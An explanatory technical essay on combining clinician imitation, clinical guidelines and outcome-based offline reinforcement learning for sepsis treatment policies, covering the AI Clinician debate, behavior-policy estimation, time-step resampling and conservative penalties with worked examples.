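# Treatment policies that combine clinician imitation, clinical guidelines and outcome rewards

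## Two ways to learn treatment from records, and why people combine them

Hospitals record each patient's measurements, treatments and outcomes. Researchers use these records to build treatment policies. A treatment policy is a rule that assigns each patient state a treatment or a probability for each treatment. A policy can be used to choose the next dose, whereas a risk score only estimates how likely a patient is to die.

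A computer can learn a treatment rule by copying the clinicians in the records. It can also look for the treatments associated with the best recorded outcomes, whether or not clinicians usually chose them. Both approaches go wrong, for different reasons, so many researchers now combine them, sometimes adding written clinical guidelines.

Much of this work concerns sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to infection injures its own organs. Sepsis plays a part in about one in five deaths worldwide (Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas, 2024, *ICU-Sepsis*). Clinicians treat it partly with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. They still disagree about how much of each a given patient needs, and when.

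### A hospital stay as states, actions and rewards

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. To apply it, researchers divide a hospital stay into equal time steps and describe each step with a state, an action and a reward. The *state* summarizes the patient at that moment, using details such as age, heart rate, blood pressure and laboratory results. The *action* is the treatment clinicians gave during the step. The *reward* is a number that scores what followed. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) defines all three for sepsis. Its reward is zero at every step except the last, when it is positive if the patient survived and negative if the patient died.

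The method assumes that the state includes everything in a patient's past that is relevant to their future, but no hospital record is quite that complete. The list of actions also affects what the method recommends. When Gottesman's team let a program decide only whether to put patients on a breathing tube, it recommended the tube noticeably more often than clinicians did. The program had learned to recognize patients who needed more care, but the tube was the only treatment it could recommend. The excess disappeared once the team added fluids and vasopressors to the list.

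The *action value*, or Q-value, is the estimated long-term reward of giving a treatment now and following a stated policy afterwards. For a policy that always takes the best available action, it obeys a simple equation:

Q(s, a) = r + γ × (average, over the possible next states s′, of the highest Q-value in s′)

Here s is the state, a is the action and r is the immediate reward. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Using the equation, a computer can work backwards from the death or discharge that ends each stay and assign values to earlier decisions. With a reward of 1 for survival, 0 for death and no discounting, as in Choudhary's benchmark, the action value is a probability of survival.

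*Behavior cloning*, the simplest form of imitation, trains a model by supervised learning to predict the clinician's recorded choice, without estimating action values. Its target is the *clinician policy*, also called the behavior policy, meaning the probabilities with which clinicians in the records chose each treatment in a given state. *Offline reinforcement learning* uses action values to learn a policy that maximizes expected long-term reward. It learns from a fixed set of records, with no new trials on patients. Some methods fall between the two and use an *inferred reward*, a reward function estimated from clinicians' choices on the assumption that those choices were roughly good.

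### The AI Clinician

In 2018, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues published *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, whose system became the template for much later work. They used 17,083 intensive care admissions from MIMIC-III, an open database from a Boston teaching hospital, and built the model on 80% of them. Each patient contributed up to 72 hours of data in four-hour steps. A clustering algorithm sorted the measurements into 750 patient states. The team divided fluids and vasopressors into five dose levels each, including zero, which gave 25 possible actions. The model received a reward of +100 if the patient survived to 90 days and −100 if the patient died.

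The team then counted how often each action in each state led to each next state, and used the counts to run policy iteration. This procedure starts with a random policy, estimates the action values under that policy, switches to the highest-valued action in every state, and repeats until the policy stops changing.

The team estimated the value of the learned policy at 84.5 and of the clinicians' policy at 56.9, on the scale from −100 to +100, using 79,073 admissions from 128 other intensive care units. The learned policy recommended less fluid than clinicians gave and recommended vasopressors more often, 30% of the time compared with 17%. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones. This doesn't show that following the recommendations lowered mortality, since patients who needed unusual doses may have been sicker to begin with.

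*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) still uses the template's four-hour step and 25-dose grid for a policy built on a language model.

Within months, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) criticized the work in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They found one of the published results odd. In most of the original team's 500 versions of the model, a policy of giving no fluids or vasopressors scored higher than the clinicians. They attributed this partly to the scoring method, which estimates a new policy's value from past stays and gives the most weight to those in which clinicians happened to do what the policy advises. Stays in which clinicians did something else count for almost nothing, whatever the outcome. Some patients die despite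 good, aggressive care. Those deaths lower the clinicians' score but have almost no effect on the score of a policy that would have withheld the care.

Jeter and colleagues also criticized the design's four-hour steps and its reward. Blood pressure can collapse and recover on a vasopressor within a single step, and the summary of that step may then show normal pressure together with a vasopressor, which is a misleading example to learn from. The reward came only at the end of the stay, so it didn't directly link a dose to the blood pressure the dose was meant to correct. In their own re-creation, with 5,366 patients and one-hour steps, one patient's pressure stayed below the recommended minimum for much of a 15-hour stretch while the program advised no treatment.

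A month later, the original team replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019) that their system was a proof of concept, far from ready for use with patients. They pointed out that Jeter's model was different from theirs and had been trained on a small, unusual group of patients who had all received both treatments. They also defended the late reward, because trials had shown that improving short-term measures such as blood pressure or urine output can worsen survival, and experienced clinicians warn their juniors that "making the numbers look good" may be the wrong aim.

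The reply adequately addresses the single patient, an example from someone else's model, but is weaker on the scoring problem. The team explained that the no-treatment policy scores well because only patients who received nothing, the healthiest ones, remain in its sample. They argued that this effect could not explain the AI Clinician's score, because the AI Clinician gives more vasopressor than clinicians do. That argument rules out the simplest form of the bias, but in making it the team also concedes that a policy can score well because of which patients remain in its sample and how few there may be. Researchers track this second problem with the effective sample size. Gottesman and colleagues, including three members of the AI Clinician team, had already compared four policies on similar records and found the estimates too close together and too variable for firm conclusions.

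### A small example

In this invented example, the records contain 200 patients in the same state, all already receiving a vasopressor. Clinicians made one of four choices for each patient, and care then continued as usual. The reward is 1 for survival and 0 for death, so the action value of each choice is its estimated survival rate.

| Choice | Patients | Clinician policy | Survived | Estimated survival |
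|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the dose | 100 | 0.50 | 70 | 0.70 |
| Raise it slightly | 80 | 0.40 | 60 | 0.75 |
| Raise it sharply | 16 | 0.08 | 13 | 0.8125 |
| Add a second drug | 4 | 0.02 | 4 | 1.00 |

A policy that imitates the clinicians perfectly makes each choice as often as they did, so its expected survival is 0.50 × 0.70 + 0.40 × 0.75 + 0.08 × 0.8125 + 0.02 × 1.00 = 0.735. This equals the clinicians' actual survival rate, 147 out of 200 patients. But many imitation models output only the most likely choice. Such a model would hold the dose for everyone, and if the estimates are right, its expected survival would be 0.70, lower than the clinicians' rate.

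Pure maximization adds the second drug for everyone and predicts that all of them will live, based on the records of only four patients.

### What imitation misses

The clinicians in the example held the dose half the time, although a slight increase was associated with better survival in a fair number of patients. Behavior cloning cannot detect this because it does not use the survival column in training. Weisenthal (2025), in *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat*, illustrates the problem with statins, which lower cholesterol. If a medical community prescribes statins based on cholesterol levels alone, a model trained to copy its prescriptions will do the same, because the training does not use data on heart attacks or strokes. Such a model can be no better informed than the clinicians it copies. Weisenthal does not dismiss imitation, since departing from standard practice carries its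 own risks.

It can also be worse, because the records contain decisions that were never meant to help the patient survive. Ren and Liao (2026), in *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, trained a model to predict clinicians' doses of fluids and vasopressors, then varied the patient's lactate while holding the other inputs fixed. Lactate is a substance in the blood that rises in septic shock, and guidelines call for more support when it is high. However, the model's predicted treatment was about 15% lower at moderate to high lactate than at the lowest lactate, and it recovered only partly at the extremes. A second model, which combined imitation with outcome values and did not receive the clinicians' earlier doses as input, raised treatment by about 10% over the same range.

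Ren and Liao attribute the reversal to comfort care. When clinicians and families decide to stop trying to prolong a life, clinicians reduce vasopressors while lactate is high, and the records don't note the change of purpose. The explanation is plausible, but Ren and Liao could not test it directly without that information. Komorowski and colleagues had the same concern and excluded patients whose clinicians appeared to have withdrawn treatment. The imitating model looked better on the usual measures, with a squared prediction error of 0.0098 against 0.0742 for the model that responded sensibly. This should trouble anyone who judges models by their fit to the records.

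Small errors can also build up over a stay. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) reviews a result that applies even to a model trained on perfect demonstrations, which errs with probability ε in situations like those it has seen. One mistake can lead to a situation that its training did not cover, where it may keep making mistakes until the end. The worst-case number of mistakes over H steps therefore grows with H²ε, rather than with Hε as it would if one mistake did not lead to others. A 72-hour stay in four-hour steps gives an H of 18, so with a 1% error rate, Hε is 0.18 and H²ε is 3.24. This is an upper limit, and the number may be lower for real patients.

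### Why maximization favors the treatments nobody has tested

If the second drug's true survival rate were 0.70, no better than holding the dose, all four patients who received it would still survive about 24% of the time. If one of them had died, the drug's estimate would have dropped from 1.00 to 0.75, the same as the estimate for a slight dose increase. One more death among the 100 patients whose dose clinicians held would have lowered the estimate for holding by only one percentage point.

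If the drug's few patients had done badly by chance, the maximizing policy would not choose it, so the error would do no harm. The policy chooses treatments whose patients did well by chance, and one is more likely to look perfect when many treatments are rarely used. With ten such treatments, each given to four patients and each with a true survival rate of 0.70, the chance that at least one shows four survivors out of four is about 94%. The AI Clinician's grid has 750 × 25 = 18,750 combinations of state and action. Its training records held roughly 197,000 decisions, or about ten per combination, but clinicians' choices cluster, so many combinations had far fewer.

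The second drug lacks *data support*, which is how often clinicians in the records gave a treatment to similar patients. The less support a treatment has, the less its estimated value can be trusted. A neural network will estimate a value even for a treatment with no support, by extrapolating from others. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues, 2021) points out that such estimates can be too high even when the records contain only excellent decisions. The equation for Q-values uses the highest value in the next state to calculate the value of the current one, so an overestimate late in the stay also inflates the values of earlier decisions.

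A program that learns only from records cannot try the overrated treatment, observe that it fails and correct the estimate. Levine and colleagues reproduce an experiment with a simulated running robot in which performance first improved and then collapsed as training on fixed data continued. Larger data sets did not generally prevent the collapse.

Gottesman and colleagues found that their learned sepsis policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients, which seems absurd. Clinicians had treated nearly all of these patients aggressively, and many died anyway, so aggressive treatment had a low estimated value. The records contained no comparable untreated patients, so there was no evidence that minimal treatment would be worse.

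The AI Clinician was not a pure maximizer in this sense, because its builders excluded transitions that occurred fewer than five times. Komorowski and colleagues replied to Jeter with the reassurance that in 513 of the 750 states, the policy recommended an action that clinicians had taken more than 5% of the time. But in the other 237 states, nearly a third, it recommended an action they had taken at most 5% of the time. More data from the same hospitals would add evidence about these rare actions only slowly, because clinicians would keep avoiding them, sometimes for reasons the records leave out (hidden confounding).

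Researchers have three main remedies. They can keep the policy close to what clinicians did, which limits the search for better outcomes mainly to treatments with enough data to judge them. They can build in clinical guidelines, either as limits on the policy's options or as part of its reward. Or they can have the policy defer to the clinician in uncertain cases, either by making no recommendation or by offering several options.

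## Preparing the records and estimating what clinicians do

To keep a policy close to clinicians' behavior, researchers must first estimate that behavior. They have to infer the clinician policy from hospital records, which contain only individual choices, such as the dose a patient received at a particular hour. In the small example, 200 patients shared one state, so counting was enough to estimate the probabilities. Real patients differ in dozens of measurements, and researchers have to decide which of them to treat as alike. They also have to work out what the clinician knew when choosing the dose, which is harder than it looks.

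### What counts as a treatment

Most sepsis studies use the AI Clinician's 25-dose grid. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) uses a version in which the second-highest fluid level runs from 250 to 500 ml per hour. Over a four-hour step, that one action covers anything from one to two liters.

With broad categories, each estimate is based on more patients. Merging the slight and sharp dose increases in the small example gives a single action, "raise the dose", with 96 patients and a survival rate of 0.76. This estimate is less subject to chance than the 0.8125 based on 16 patients, but a policy that recommends the merged action doesn't specify how far to raise the dose.

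The entry in the record may also be wrong. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) points out that it may show an order rather than a delivered dose. *Learning from the Unseen* (2026) treats the documented medication as an imperfect record of the one the patient received. Standard methods for estimating a policy's value then don't apply directly, because they need the true action.

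Sometimes interventions are missing from the record. *Imitation learning for clinical decision support in pediatric ECMO* (2026) concerns children on a machine that oxygenates their blood outside the body. The data had no intervention times, so the researchers inferred interventions from their apparent effects. If a child's arterial oxygen pressure rose from 50 to 100 mmHg, they assumed that a clinician had acted to raise it. This rule misses treatments that had no effect and counts children who improved unaided as treated. An imitation model can perhaps tolerate these errors, but a model that estimates treatment effects from such labels would find that treatment nearly always works.

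### Fitting the probabilities

The AI Clinician counted the choices clinicians made in each of its 750 clusters. Counting is transparent, but it treats all patients in a cluster as interchangeable, and its estimates for rare choices are imprecise. For example, if 4 of 200 patients received the second drug, the estimated probability is 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.005 to 0.05.

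A nearest-neighbor model estimates what clinicians do without using fixed clusters. For each patient, it finds the *k* most similar moments in the records and calculates the share in which clinicians chose each treatment. Sun and Tang set *k* to five times the square root of the number of records, which would mean 500 neighbors among 10,000 records. The estimates depend on how the researchers measure similarity.

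Decision trees split patients by a series of questions about their measurements until each group contains patients whom clinicians treated alike, and a random forest averages many such trees. Neural networks compute the probabilities from the measurements directly. Researchers usually train them to minimize the cross-entropy:

loss = −(1/n) × Σ log μ̂(aᵢ | sᵢ)

Here μ̂(aᵢ | sᵢ) is the probability the model gave to the treatment that clinician i chose, and n is the number of recorded choices. The loss falls as these probabilities rise. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2018) fitted a small network this way, used it as the starting point for a new policy, and improved that policy in small steps to keep it close to what clinicians do.

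It can help to structure the model around how clinicians decide. Matsson, Litman and Johansson (2025), in *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*, noticed that patients with rheumatoid arthritis mostly stay on their current drug, and that a single decision tree therefore captures little else. They used one tree to predict whether the patient switches and another to predict the new drug. The small example can be split into the same two steps. Clinicians change treatment with probability 0.50, and when they do, they choose a slight increase 80% of the time, so the overall probability of a slight increase is 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.40.

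Matsson's team scored the models by AUROC, the chance that a model gives a treatment a higher probability in a case where clinicians chose it than in one where they didn't. Guessing scores 50%. For arthritis, the two-tree design with a third tree for the first prescription scored 94.9%, against 92.0% for a single tree and 91.8% for a recurrent neural network that used the patient's full history. For sepsis, the network scored slightly higher, at 88.1% against 86.8%. Arthritis patients see their doctor every few months and switching treatment is a distinct decision, whereas clinicians in intensive care adjust fluids and vasopressors continuously.

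### Why a good predictor can give bad probabilities

AUROC depends only on ranking, so halving the second drug's predicted probability for every patient would not change the AUROC for that drug. But hybrids and most off-policy evaluation use the probabilities themselves, so they need a *calibrated* model. When such a model gives a treatment a probability of 20%, clinicians should have chosen that treatment in about 20% of those cases.

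*Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Raghu, Gottesman and colleagues, 2018) reports that in a simulated navigation task of 15 steps, an average error of 0.06 in the estimated action probabilities could put the estimated value of a new policy off by more than 50%. The errors grow because evaluation multiplies together a ratio of probabilities from each step. If the true probability is 0.50 and the estimate is 0.44 at every step, each ratio is about 14% too high, and the product of fifteen such ratios is almost seven times too large.

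The same team then compared four models of clinicians' sepsis treatment. The table shows the average distance between each model's probabilities and a reference, where 0 means they are identical and 1 means they don't overlap. Severity is the SOFA score, which rises as organs fail.

| Severity | Nearest neighbors | Neural network | Random forest | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
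| 5–9 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| 10–13 | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 14–23 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.36 |

The neural network performed worst for the sickest patients, who were also the smallest group, and its predictions were often wrong with high confidence. However, the comparison favors the nearest-neighbor method because the reference distribution also came from nearest neighbors, in held-out data.

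Raghu and colleagues also ran a more convincing test. They divided the patients into two sets and treated clinicians' behavior in one set as a new policy. They calculated that policy's average outcome directly and compared it with an estimate made from the other set. With a random division, the mean squared error was 2.48 using nearest neighbors and 4.04 using the neural network. With a division that made treatment differ more between the two sets, the errors were 2.04 and 4.65. Nearest neighbors lost this advantage when the team used an evaluation method that also relies on estimated action values, because the error then came mainly from those values.

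A treatment that clinicians never gave to similar patients gets a probability of zero, and evaluation methods that divide by that probability fail. Pei and colleagues raise any probability below 0.0001 to 0.0001 and rescale the rest. They also fit the clinician model on one part of the records and select it on another, without using test outcomes. However, Hanna, Niekum and Stone (2018), in *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy*, found that estimating the probabilities from the same records used for evaluation often gives smaller errors than estimating them from separate records, or even than using the true probabilities. For example, if clinicians hold the dose half the time on average but held it in 55 of 100 recorded cases, an estimate of 0.55 corrects for the five extra cases.

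### Whose behavior to copy

Models usually imitate all the clinicians who worked at the hospital that supplied the data. The estimate is then an average that may not match any individual clinician's practice. If half the clinicians in the small example always held the dose and the other half never did, the estimated probability of holding it would still be 0.50.

Matsson's team instead recommended each state's most common treatment to every patient in that state. In arthritis, they estimated that this would lower a standard disease activity score by 1.8 points per visit compared with current practice. In sepsis, they estimated the policy's value at 74.1, against 71.6 for clinicians, on a scale from −100 to +100, but the effective sample size was only 64 out of 2,297 patients. The rule can also make outcomes worse, as in the small example, where the most common treatment isn't the best one.

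A team could also copy only specialists, on the assumption that they choose better. That leaves fewer records, and perhaps none for a treatment like the second drug. Specialists also tend to receive the harder cases. If the recorded state doesn't capture what made a case hard, the model will learn aggressive treatment and recommend it for ordinary patients too.

Other researchers copy only the treatment of patients who survived. This makes treatments with above-average survival more likely and those with below-average survival less likely:

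μ(a | s, survived) = μ(a | s) × P(survived | s, a) / P(survived | s)

In the small example, the probability of holding the dose falls from 0.50 to 0.476 and that of the second drug rises from 0.02 to 0.027. Expected survival rises only from 0.735 to 0.739. The method discards a larger share of the records in sicker groups, where evidence is scarcest. If only one patient in five survives, it discards 80% of them. It also favors light treatment if the survivors were less ill in ways the record doesn't show. *Reinforced Sequential Decision-Making for Sepsis Treatment* (2024) argues that the discarded stays may show which actions to avoid, and trains its model to move away from the choices made in them. That assumes the choices contributed to the deaths, which is often doubtful in intensive care.

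Leaving out patients who died has the advantage of removing most comfort care. In the studies Ren and Liao cite, the share of intensive care deaths that followed withdrawal of life support ranged from 0% to 84%. A model fitted to all patients can therefore learn very different behavior from one hospital than from another, even if both treat survivors identically. Excluding the stays in which clinicians withdrew treatment would be better than excluding every death, but it requires a record of when the goal of care changed.

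### When the record puts the effect before the cause

Even with the right clinicians and a calibrated model, the records can pair a treatment with the wrong state. Suppose a patient on a vasopressor has a steady blood pressure of 72 mmHg, above the usual minimum of 65. At 08:00 it drops to 56, and at 08:30 the clinician raises the dose. The pressure returns to 72 and stays there. Researchers then cut the day into four-hour windows and average the pressure in each.

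| Window | Average pressure | Dose |
|---|---|---|
| 04:00–08:00 | 72 | Held |
| 08:00–12:00 | 70 | Raised |
| 12:00–16:00 | 72 | Held |

The simplest approach pairs each window's average with the treatment given in the same window. A pressure of 70 is then paired with a dose increase, and the model learns that clinicians raise the dose when pressure is normal. But the average is 70 only because the higher dose had already been working for three and a half hours. The model therefore treats a result of the dose increase as the reason for it. It also underestimates the drug's effect, because the pressure seems to rise from 70 to 72 when it actually rose from 56 to 72. In real use, the window's average would also not be available until noon, long after the decision.

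The remedy is to shift the action index by one, which pairs each state with the treatment in the next window. Sun and Tang do this, following *Off by a Beat*, a study of temporal misalignment by Tang, Yao, Wiens and Parbhoo. The state then contains only what a clinician could have known when the treatment window began.

In the shifted timeline, however, the 04:00 average of 72 is paired with the dose increase, and the next state is 70. It looks as if the clinician raised the dose for no reason and the pressure then fell. The drop that prompted the decision happened inside the treatment window, so the timeline records it as an outcome.

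Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, found that this happens most of the time in real data. Among 12,238 intensive care patients on insulin infusions, they identified about 41,000 occasions on which clinicians changed the infusion after a high or low glucose reading. With the shifted windows, more than 70% of these reading-and-change pairs appeared in reverse order even with one-hour steps, and wider windows reversed more of them. The median delay between a high reading and a higher dose was 14 minutes. If readings come at random times, a pair 14 minutes apart falls within the same hour about 77% of the time, and within the same four-hour window about 94% of the time.

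The shift is still right because a policy can only act on what has already happened, but shifting cannot recover a measurement lost in the averaging.

Clinicians can catch some faults in a study's design by reading individual cases. *Trajectory Inspection* (Ji, Oberst et al., 2020) compared the course that a sepsis model predicted for a patient with what actually happened. The model predicted that some patients would leave the hospital while still on vasopressors, which clinicians would find implausible.

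### How long a step should be

Shorter time steps lose less information but divide each stay into more decisions. Adams, Saria and Rosenblum (2020), in *The Impact of Time Series Length and Discretization on Longitudinal Causal Estimation*, describe this as a trade-off between bias and variance. Wide windows can cause bias by discarding information that guided treatment, so the analysis can't adjust for it. With narrow windows, the variance of estimates that reweight patients can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

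The bias can reverse a conclusion. In *Discretizing Logged Interaction Data Biases Learning for Decision-Making*, Schulam and Saria (2018) simulated a measurement that treatment raises, with treatment more likely after low readings. They fitted the same model to data grouped into windows of 1, 10, 20 and 25 time units. With the two widest windows, the model concluded that treatment lowers the measurement. When treatment did not depend on earlier readings, the model was right at every window width. A model that used the exact times was right in both cases.

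Sun and Tang made the first controlled comparison of time-step sizes for sepsis treatment, using steps of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours. They used 18,377 intensive care stays from MIMIC-III and trained policies that could choose a treatment only if the estimated probability of clinicians choosing it was high enough. Policies with different step sizes would normally be tested on different data, so they converted the actions and tested every policy at all four step sizes. Survival scored 100 and death 0, and the clinicians' average was 94.09.

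With nearest neighbors used to estimate clinician behavior, the two-hour policy was the only one that never scored below the clinicians, with results from 94.13 to 96.26. The four-hour policy fell to 91.35 on two-hour data, but on four-hour data all the policies scored between 94.4 and 94.9. Many of the confidence intervals include the clinicians' score, so this is modest evidence for shorter time steps.

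The choice of clinician model mattered at least as much. Policies trained with the nearest-neighbor model fell below the clinicians in 7 of 32 comparisons, and those trained with a neural network did so in 12. Part of that gap may come from the evaluation, which used the nearest-neighbor estimate for both sets of policies.

Frost's team tested policies on virtual patients and reached a much more negative conclusion. They used a diabetes simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of animal studies, with 30 virtual patients, 18 for training and 6 for the final test. A deliberately imperfect program acted as the clinician and adjusted insulin at irregular intervals of 10 minutes to two hours. The team kept one copy of the data unchanged and resampled others into steps of 10 minutes, two hours and four hours. On each copy they trained three kinds of policy, one by behavior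 cloning and two by offline reinforcement learning methods that keep a policy close to the recorded treatments, with 50 training runs each.

The two reinforcement learning methods clearly outperformed the simulated clinician when trained on the original timings. When trained on four-hour steps, every policy did worse than the simulated clinician, and up to 60% worse than the same method trained on the original timings. Behavior cloning, which was copying a competent clinician from a distorted record, did especially badly on the two-hour and four-hour data. Nearly all its simulated treatments ended early because glucose had reached a dangerous extreme.

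Retrospective evaluation did not reveal the harm. For policies trained on two-hour and four-hour steps, it predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than they achieved with the virtual patients. Sun and Tang's evaluation was also retrospective and used resampled records, so the small differences they found don't show that four-hour steps are safe. However, the simulator may exaggerate the harm. Its decisions came at random times, whereas real clinicians act faster when a patient deteriorates, and its policies were given only a few measurements.

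Frost and colleagues recommend keeping the real intervals between decisions, which requires only a small change to the equation for action values. If a treatment lasts Δt time units before the next decision, the value of the next state is multiplied by γ^Δt instead of γ, and r includes all the reward collected in between. With γ = 0.99 and ten-minute units, the factor for a one-hour interval is 0.99⁶, or about 0.94. The mathematics is old, but only one of the 50 healthcare studies they reviewed explicitly modeled irregular decision times, while 43 had resampled the data.

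### Staying close to the wrong clinician

Keeping a policy near clinician behavior protects patients from badly estimated treatments only if the estimate of that behavior is accurate. Both of Frost's reinforcement learning methods had this safeguard but failed on four-hour steps, because they stayed close to treatment patterns that the resampling had created.

If the model underestimates how often clinicians use a treatment, a policy restricted to common treatments may lose a good option. In the small example, clinicians raise the dose sharply 8% of the time, so with a cutoff of 5%, an estimate of 3% removes that choice. If the model overestimates how often clinicians use the second drug, the same cutoff could allow it based on data from four patients.

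Suppose misaligned records lead a model to estimate that clinicians hold the dose with probability 0.80 instead of 0.50 and increase it slightly with probability 0.10 instead of 0.40. A policy that follows this estimate exactly has an expected survival of 0.80 × 0.70 + 0.10 × 0.75 + 0.08 × 0.8125 + 0.02 × 1.00 = 0.72, which is worse than the clinicians' 0.735. An evaluation that reweights patients by comparing the policy with the same mistaken estimate would give every patient a weight of 1, because the two match, and would estimate the policy's survival rate at 0.735.

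## Penalizing departures from clinician behavior

Once researchers have estimated the clinician policy, they can optimize a new policy for better outcomes while penalizing departures from clinicians' choices. The new policy then departs from those choices only where the expected gain exceeds the penalty. A large enough estimated gain can always outweigh this kind of penalty, whereas a support threshold excludes rare treatments altogether.

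### Adding imitation to the reward

The simplest design puts both aims into one score:

score = (1 − ε) × (expected reward) − ε × (imitation loss)

The imitation loss is usually the cross-entropy loss from behavior cloning. Training is pure cloning when ε = 1 and pure maximization when ε = 0.

In the small example, the best-scoring policy at ε = 0.5 gives the second drug to 2.7% of patients, barely more than the clinicians' 2%. But this result depends on the units of the reward. If the reward is +15 for survival and −15 for death, instead of 1 and 0, the best-scoring policy at the same ε gives the drug to 88% of patients, even though the patients and the evidence haven't changed. So an ε that keeps a policy close to clinician behavior in one study may let it depart too far in another that uses different reward units.

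### A divergence penalty

Another design measures the distance between the two policies directly. For each state, it chooses the probabilities π that maximize

Σ π(a | s) × Q(s, a) − α × Σ π(a | s) × log[π(a | s) / μ(a | s)]

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero when the new policy matches the clinician policy μ, and it grows as the new policy shifts probability toward treatments clinicians rarely gave. The best policy has a simple form:

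π(a | s) = μ(a | s) × exp(Q(s, a)/α) / Z(s)

Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The policy starts from the clinicians' probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows with the treatment's estimated value. A treatment that clinicians never gave keeps a probability of zero.

With α = 0.1, the factors for the four choices, relative to holding the dose, are 1, 1.65, 3.08 and 20.1. Multiplying them by 0.50, 0.40, 0.08 and 0.02 and rescaling gives 28% for holding the dose, 36% for a slight increase, 14% for a sharp increase and 22% for the second drug. The last column of this table shows what would happen if the second drug's true survival rate were 0.70 and the other estimates were right.

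| α | Share given the second drug | Predicted survival | Survival if the drug's true rate is 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large (clinician policy) | 2% | 0.735 | 0.729 |
| 1 | 2.6% | 0.738 | 0.730 |
| 0.1 | 22% | 0.800 | 0.734 |
| 0.05 | 77% | 0.946 | 0.713 |
| 0.01 | 100% | 1.00 | 0.70 |

At α = 0.1 the policy slightly outperforms the clinicians even if the second drug is overrated, because it also gives more patients a dose increase. At α = 0.05 it does worse than the clinicians, yet predicted survival rises steadily as α falls. A developer who picked the α with the highest predicted survival would therefore always pick the smallest one available.

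The 22% also depends on the outcomes of only four patients. If one of them had died, the drug's share at α = 0.1 would have fallen to 2.3%.

The formula uses only the clinicians' probabilities and the Q-values, so a developer can change α without retraining either model. Pei and colleagues also set the balance between imitation and outcomes after training, when their system selects a dose. Their language model writes its rationale after the selection, so the rationale can't influence the treatment.

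### Conservative Q-learning

The designs above leave the Q-values alone and penalize the policy. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, lower the Q-values themselves. The most widely used version of their method minimizes this loss, averaged over the records:

loss = ½ × (error in the Q-value equation)² + α × [log Σ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, recorded treatment)]

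The sum runs over all treatments, and its logarithm is large when any Q-value is large. Minimizing this logarithm pushes all the Q-values down, especially the high ones. Subtracting the Q-value of the recorded treatment pushes the values of common treatments back up. Rare treatments get little of this push, so their values fall.

For the small example, the loss is lowest at these values:

| Choice | Estimate from the records | α = 0.01 | α = 0.02 | α = 0.05 | α = 1 |
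|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the dose | 0.70 | 0.705 | 0.710 | 0.724 | 0.88 |
| Raise it slightly | 0.75 | 0.754 | 0.757 | 0.766 | 0.80 |
| Raise it sharply | 0.8125 | 0.791 | 0.769 | 0.703 | −0.10 |
| Add a second drug | 1.00 | 0.873 | 0.766 | 0.519 | −1.03 |

The top-valued choice changes from the second drug to a sharp increase, then to a slight increase, and finally to holding the dose, which is what a cloned policy would choose. The values are also no longer survival rates, since one of them is −1.03 and a survival rate can't be negative. They can still rank treatments, but clinicians should not read them as a patient's chance of survival.

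Kumar's team proved that, in a related version of the method, the estimated value of the whole policy is no higher than its true value if α is large enough. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) finds that, without approximation error, the gap between the estimated and true values depends on the Pearson χ² divergence between the learned policy π and the clinicians' policy μ, Σ π²/μ − 1. Giving everyone a slight increase has a divergence of 1.5, and giving everyone the second drug has one of 49. The paper's method also lets the developer set a tolerance for how far the policy may depart from the data.

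If α is too small, the method fails to protect patients, as in the example with α = 0.01. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that conservative Q-learning can still give high values to treatments with weak support, and tests a version with an added safeguard.

### Four patients or four hundred

Suppose the records held 20,000 patients instead of 200, in the same proportions. Then 400 patients would have received the second drug and all of them would have survived, which is strong evidence. The divergence penalty and conservative Q-learning would still give the same results as before, because they use the clinicians' probabilities, and 400 out of 20,000 is still 2%.

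A developer could lower α as the number of records grows, and the theory of conservative Q-learning supports doing so. But developers usually use one α for the whole data set, which may have 20 patients in one clinical state and thousands in another.

Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning over Behavioral Cloning?*, analyze a penalty that does depend on n, the number of patients given each treatment. For a single decision with a reward of 0 or 1, and leaving out a logarithmic factor, the penalty lowers each estimate Q by √(Q/n) + 1/n. With 200 patients in total, the adjusted values are 0.61 for holding the dose, 0.64 for a slight increase, 0.52 for a sharp increase and 0.25 for the second drug, so the policy chooses a slight increase. With 20,000 patients, the second drug's adjusted value is 0.95, and the policy chooses it instead. A careful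 reader of the table would reason the same way, but the penalty is harder to apply to real patients because no two share exactly the same state.

### Clinical systems, 2018 to 2023

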